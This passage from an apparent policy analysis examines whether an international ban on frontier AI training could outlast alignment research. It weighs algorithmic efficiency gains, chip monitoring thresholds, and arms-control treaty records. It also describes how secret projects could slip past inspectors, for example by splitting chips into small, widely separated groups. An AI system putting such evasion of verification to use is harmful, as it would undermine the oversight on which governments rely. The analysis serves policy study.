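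Yudkowsky and Soares say that "carefully targeted biotech-focused AI" might speed up the work. MIRI expects a long moratorium to leave room for such narrow AI, but its draft agreement would not automatically permit it. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has about 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per letter, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the draft's limit. Existing models like it could keep running under a ban, but training a better one would need an exception. The draft allows exceptions for medical technology, but officials would have to decide whether making healthy people smarter counts as medicine.

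Emulation is more likely to conflict with a ban. Tracing billions of cells through brain scans by hand would take far too long, so the builders would need AI to do it, though narrow image-recognition AI would probably be enough. Running the emulation could be a bigger problem. If one emulated brain needed 10^18 operations a second, which is a rough guess, it would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in less than 12 days. That limit applies to training and not to running a finished system, but an emulated brain would learn while it ran, so it would be difficult to say which it was doing. Inspectors would also struggle to tell a copy of a person from an AI that its owners described as one.

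A ban could rule out some brain–computer interfaces. An implant that helps someone's own brain work better needs little computing power. But if an implant made its user brilliant by sending hard questions to a powerful computer, the added intelligence would come from the computer, which would be running the kind of AI the ban is meant to prevent.

AI would help the genetic methods mostly by speeding up the laboratory work. If people working without AI needed 30 years to perfect iterated selection, and the children then needed 25 years to grow up and train, the first enhanced researchers would start work after 55 years. AI that made the laboratory work five times as fast would cut the first stage to six years and the total to 31. However fast the laboratory work became, the total could not fall below 25 years, because the children would still have to grow up and train.

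## Whether a ban could outlast the research

Human researchers might solve alignment in a few decades, and enhanced ones later this century, but if the ban collapses first, companies can go back to building superintelligence with alignment unsolved. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, says the kind of agreement his organisation has drafted "isn't the type of thing that works for 50 years". He calls it a stopgap and hopes it could hold AI back for about 10 or 20 years.

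### How better algorithms wear down a limit

Better algorithms would steadily loosen the MIRI draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after five years a training run at the limit could achieve what would take 3^5 = 243 times as much computation with today's methods. After a little over six years the factor would pass 1,000, and the limit would be as permissive as Anthony Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP is now.

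Governments could keep lowering the limit, but not for long. To offset a threefold yearly gain, they would have to cut it in just over four years to 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft's monitoring now begins. They would also have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. The draft exempts groups of up to 16 H100s, but after three years an equally strict exemption would cover less than one H100. According to MIRI, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so within five years inspectors would have to start monitoring home computers too.

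Most newer estimates are higher than threefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold a year, or about ninefold among the models with the most efficient algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about twentyfold over the next year, with an even wider range. A high figure supports MIRI's case for governments to act soon, but its estimate is within Epoch AI's range.

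*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect a ban to erode more slowly. An earlier study had estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models, added estimates from other papers, and could account for less than a hundredfold gain, or about 1.5-fold a year at most. Most of the gains they could reconstruct for large models came from two changes that help more as training runs get bigger, chiefly the switch to transformers. Epoch AI calculates that their results imply a 2.23-fold yearly gain for runs of 10^23 FLOP, but warns that the team extrapolated this from much smaller experiments.

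| Yearly gain | Source | What a fixed limit allows after 5 years | Years until it allows 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | Invented, for a successful research ban | 1.6 times as much | 72 |
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 8 times | 17 |
| 2.23-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, larger models | 55 times | 9 |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 243 times | 6 |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 7,776 times | 4 |
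| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 100,000 times | 3 |
| 20-fold | MIRI | 3.2 million times | 2 |

All the published estimates describe a period when companies were free to do research and kept training bigger models. A limit on training might itself slow the search for better algorithms. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) found that the largest advances needed a lot of computation to develop and test. Josephson expects controls on hardware to slow progress but probably not stop it, because some improvements work on models of any size. Three of these together made a small model about 3.5 times as efficient to train.

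### Why the research has to stop too

A limit on training would therefore not last long by itself. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research to hold AI back for more than a few months. If a research ban cut progress to 10% a year, the effective computation allowed by a fixed limit would grow by a factor of 1.1^30, or about 17, over 30 years. The draft's limit would then allow nearly six times the effective computation that went into DeepSeek-V3. At a threefold yearly gain, the factor would be about 200 trillion.

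Cutting progress to 10% a year would make a threefold gain take eleven and a half years instead of one. Yudkowsky and Soares think the law could achieve a great deal. In *Why a research ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they guess that making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter 99.9% of people and nearly all companies. If it deterred that share of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, only 70 would remain undeterred.

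But a few people can make a very important discovery. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2. At 10% a year, progress would take 21 years to match that one invention. Barnett also warns that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI can automate AI research.

The more a ban relies on restricting research, the more alignment work it is likely to restrict too. Epoch AI suspects that much of the recent gain in efficiency came from better training data, including text written by other models. A research ban that ignored data would therefore leave a large gap. The MIRI draft counts selecting and generating data among the methods used to create frontier models. Alignment researchers use the same methods; for example, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for Opus 4.8.

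A ban could also cover theoretical work. If Kosoy succeeded in explaining mathematically how agents learn, someone might use her theory to design a more efficient learner. In Clearer Thinking, Bourgon worries that some insights that would undermine an agreement may be theoretical or need very little computation to test. The draft forbids publishing, teaching or funding banned research. A researcher who accidentally found a more efficient training method while studying alignment could report it in confidence, but colleagues might then be unable to check the alignment result that came with it.

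### Chips, secret projects and politics

Better hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. If algorithms also brought a threefold gain each year, a secret project with a fixed budget could achieve about 900 times as much after five years as it could at the start, unless the draft's limits on chip research held.

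A secret project might not need many chips. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find a data centre with 10,000 of them, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100 chips would cost about $31 million. A project using them could reach the draft's training limit in 12 days and thirty times that limit in a year. Developers are also learning to train one model across several distant sites, so a project could split its chips into groups small enough to escape notice.

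Governments may cause some of these problems themselves. Barnett warns that a country expecting a ban might stockpile chips or refuse to let foreign inspectors into its military data centres. If countries stopped trusting the devices that monitor chips, they could as a last resort switch the chips off and let rivals verify that they are off. Alignment researchers would then lose access to frozen models and need more time, just as the ban was becoming less secure.

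Countries outside the agreement could keep developing AI openly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Political support may fade too. Barnett expects people to depend more on AI as it improves, and AI companies to use their growing wealth and influence to lobby against restraint. A war between the United States and China could end cooperation. Letting people keep using existing AI would make a ban easier to tolerate. Governments could recover from some political failures, for instance by persuading a country to readmit inspectors. But they could hardly ever reverse the publication of an algorithm, or prove to one another that they had deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

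### How long arms-control treaties have lasted

MIRI based much of its draft on arms-control treaties, whose record gives a rough idea of how long a ban might last.

| Treaty | In force | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Japan withdrew |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Since 1963 | France and China did not sign, and tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | India and Pakistan built bombs outside it, and North Korea left and did the same |
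| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I | 1994–2009 | It expired on schedule |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Since 1997 | Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
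| New START | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty later expired |

These nine treaties have been in force for a total of about 303 years, and five of them have ended. They have therefore ended at an average rate of 1.7% a year, though this comes from a small sample of well-known treaties.

A treaty can also stay in force without stopping what it was meant to stop. China tested a bomb in the atmosphere one year after the Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect, and India tested its first bomb four years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. The world survived both failures, but Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built outside their agreement as dangerous as a large nuclear war. An AI ban would therefore have to work everywhere, and it might fail more often than the rate at which these treaties have ended would suggest.

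If a ban has the same chance p of collapsing every year, it lasts n years with probability (1 − p)^n. At 2% a year, it has about a 55% chance of lasting 30 years. At 5%, the chance is about 21%. These rates are illustrations, not forecasts. The 2% figure is close to the rate at which the nine treaties ended, and 5% implies an average life of 20 years, the upper end of what Bourgon hopes for.

### Which research would finish in time

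The table compares these rates with the time each kind of research might take. The first three durations come from the invented examples used earlier. The last assumes that strongly enhanced researchers start work in 35 to 65 years and then need another 10.

| Who does the research | Years needed | Chance the ban lasts that long at 2% a year | At 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI systems, under an exception to the ban | 4 | 92% | 81% |
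| People with a frozen model | 15 | 74% | 46% |
| People without AI | 40 | 45% | 13% |
| Enhanced people | 45–75 | 22–40% | 2–10% |

If the ban lasted exactly 20 years, only researchers with AI help would finish. If it lasted 50, researchers without AI would finish too, and so would enhanced researchers if the technology arrived early.

When a ban is fragile, speed-up dependence can be nearly as serious as strict dependence. If researchers need 40 years to solve alignment without AI, they have only a 13% chance of finishing before the ban collapses if the yearly risk of collapse is 5%, and about 1.5% if it is 10%. Under strict dependence, their chance would be zero. A government that expected its ban to last 10 or 20 years would therefore have almost as much reason to allow AI help if AI only sped up the research as if the research were impossible without it.

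The ban is also likely to become more fragile as algorithms improve. Suppose the chance of collapse is 1% in the first year and rises by a tenth each year. The ban would then have about a 72% chance of lasting 15 years but less than a 1% chance of lasting 40. It might instead become more secure if people came to regard building superintelligence as unthinkable. Bourgon gives the example of the taboo on editing human embryos, which very few people break even though tens of thousands have the skills to do so. The same taboo would hinder efforts to enhance researchers.

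AI help could make the ban collapse sooner, since frozen models can also improve algorithms. If allowing it raised the yearly chance of collapse from 2% to 5%, it would be worthwhile only if it made alignment research more than about 2.5 times as fast. The frozen model in the table barely meets this threshold. Research that takes 15 years with its help has a 46% chance of finishing before the ban collapses at the higher risk, compared with 45% for people working alone for 40 years at the lower risk. Conversely, if strict research limits reduced the yearly risk from 5% to 2%, they would be worthwhile unless they made alignment research take more than 2.5 times as long.

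AI may find an answer sooner than people would, but a quick answer is useful only if it is right. Suppose people working alone have an 80% chance of finding an alignment method that works, if they have time to finish, while new AI systems have a 40% chance because their mistakes are harder to catch. If the ban has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, the overall chance of success is about 36% for people and 37% for AI. At 5% a year, it is about 10% for people and 33% for AI. Someone who distrusts AI research therefore needs a durable ban as well as good human researchers.

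### What a failed ban would still achieve

These calculations are too harsh because they count a ban that ends early as a complete failure. Scher and colleagues accept that even a short pause might help, and Bourgon wants to use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely. If human researchers need 40 years and the ban collapses after 20, they may have done half the work. AI that sped up the research tenfold could then finish it in two years, rather than the four it would have needed to do all of it. People would also have had 20 years to learn how to check what AI produces.

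How much this helps depends on how the ban ends. If a country gives a year's notice before leaving, others have some time to prepare. If intelligence agencies discover a secret project that is close to success, other countries may have only weeks. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders could then have to choose between letting that project continue and leaving the agreement so they can build superintelligence themselves. Even an incomplete alignment method would then be much better than none.

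A sudden collapse could also be more dangerous than never having had a ban. The MIRI draft lets factories continue making AI chips under supervision, so companies might have far more of them when the limits disappeared. They could then immediately train much larger models without having learned from building intermediate ones. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and closing the factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it, partly so that people could keep using existing AI. Governments could reduce the danger by limiting how many new chips factories make, but alignment researchers who rely on frozen models would then have fewer chips to run them on.
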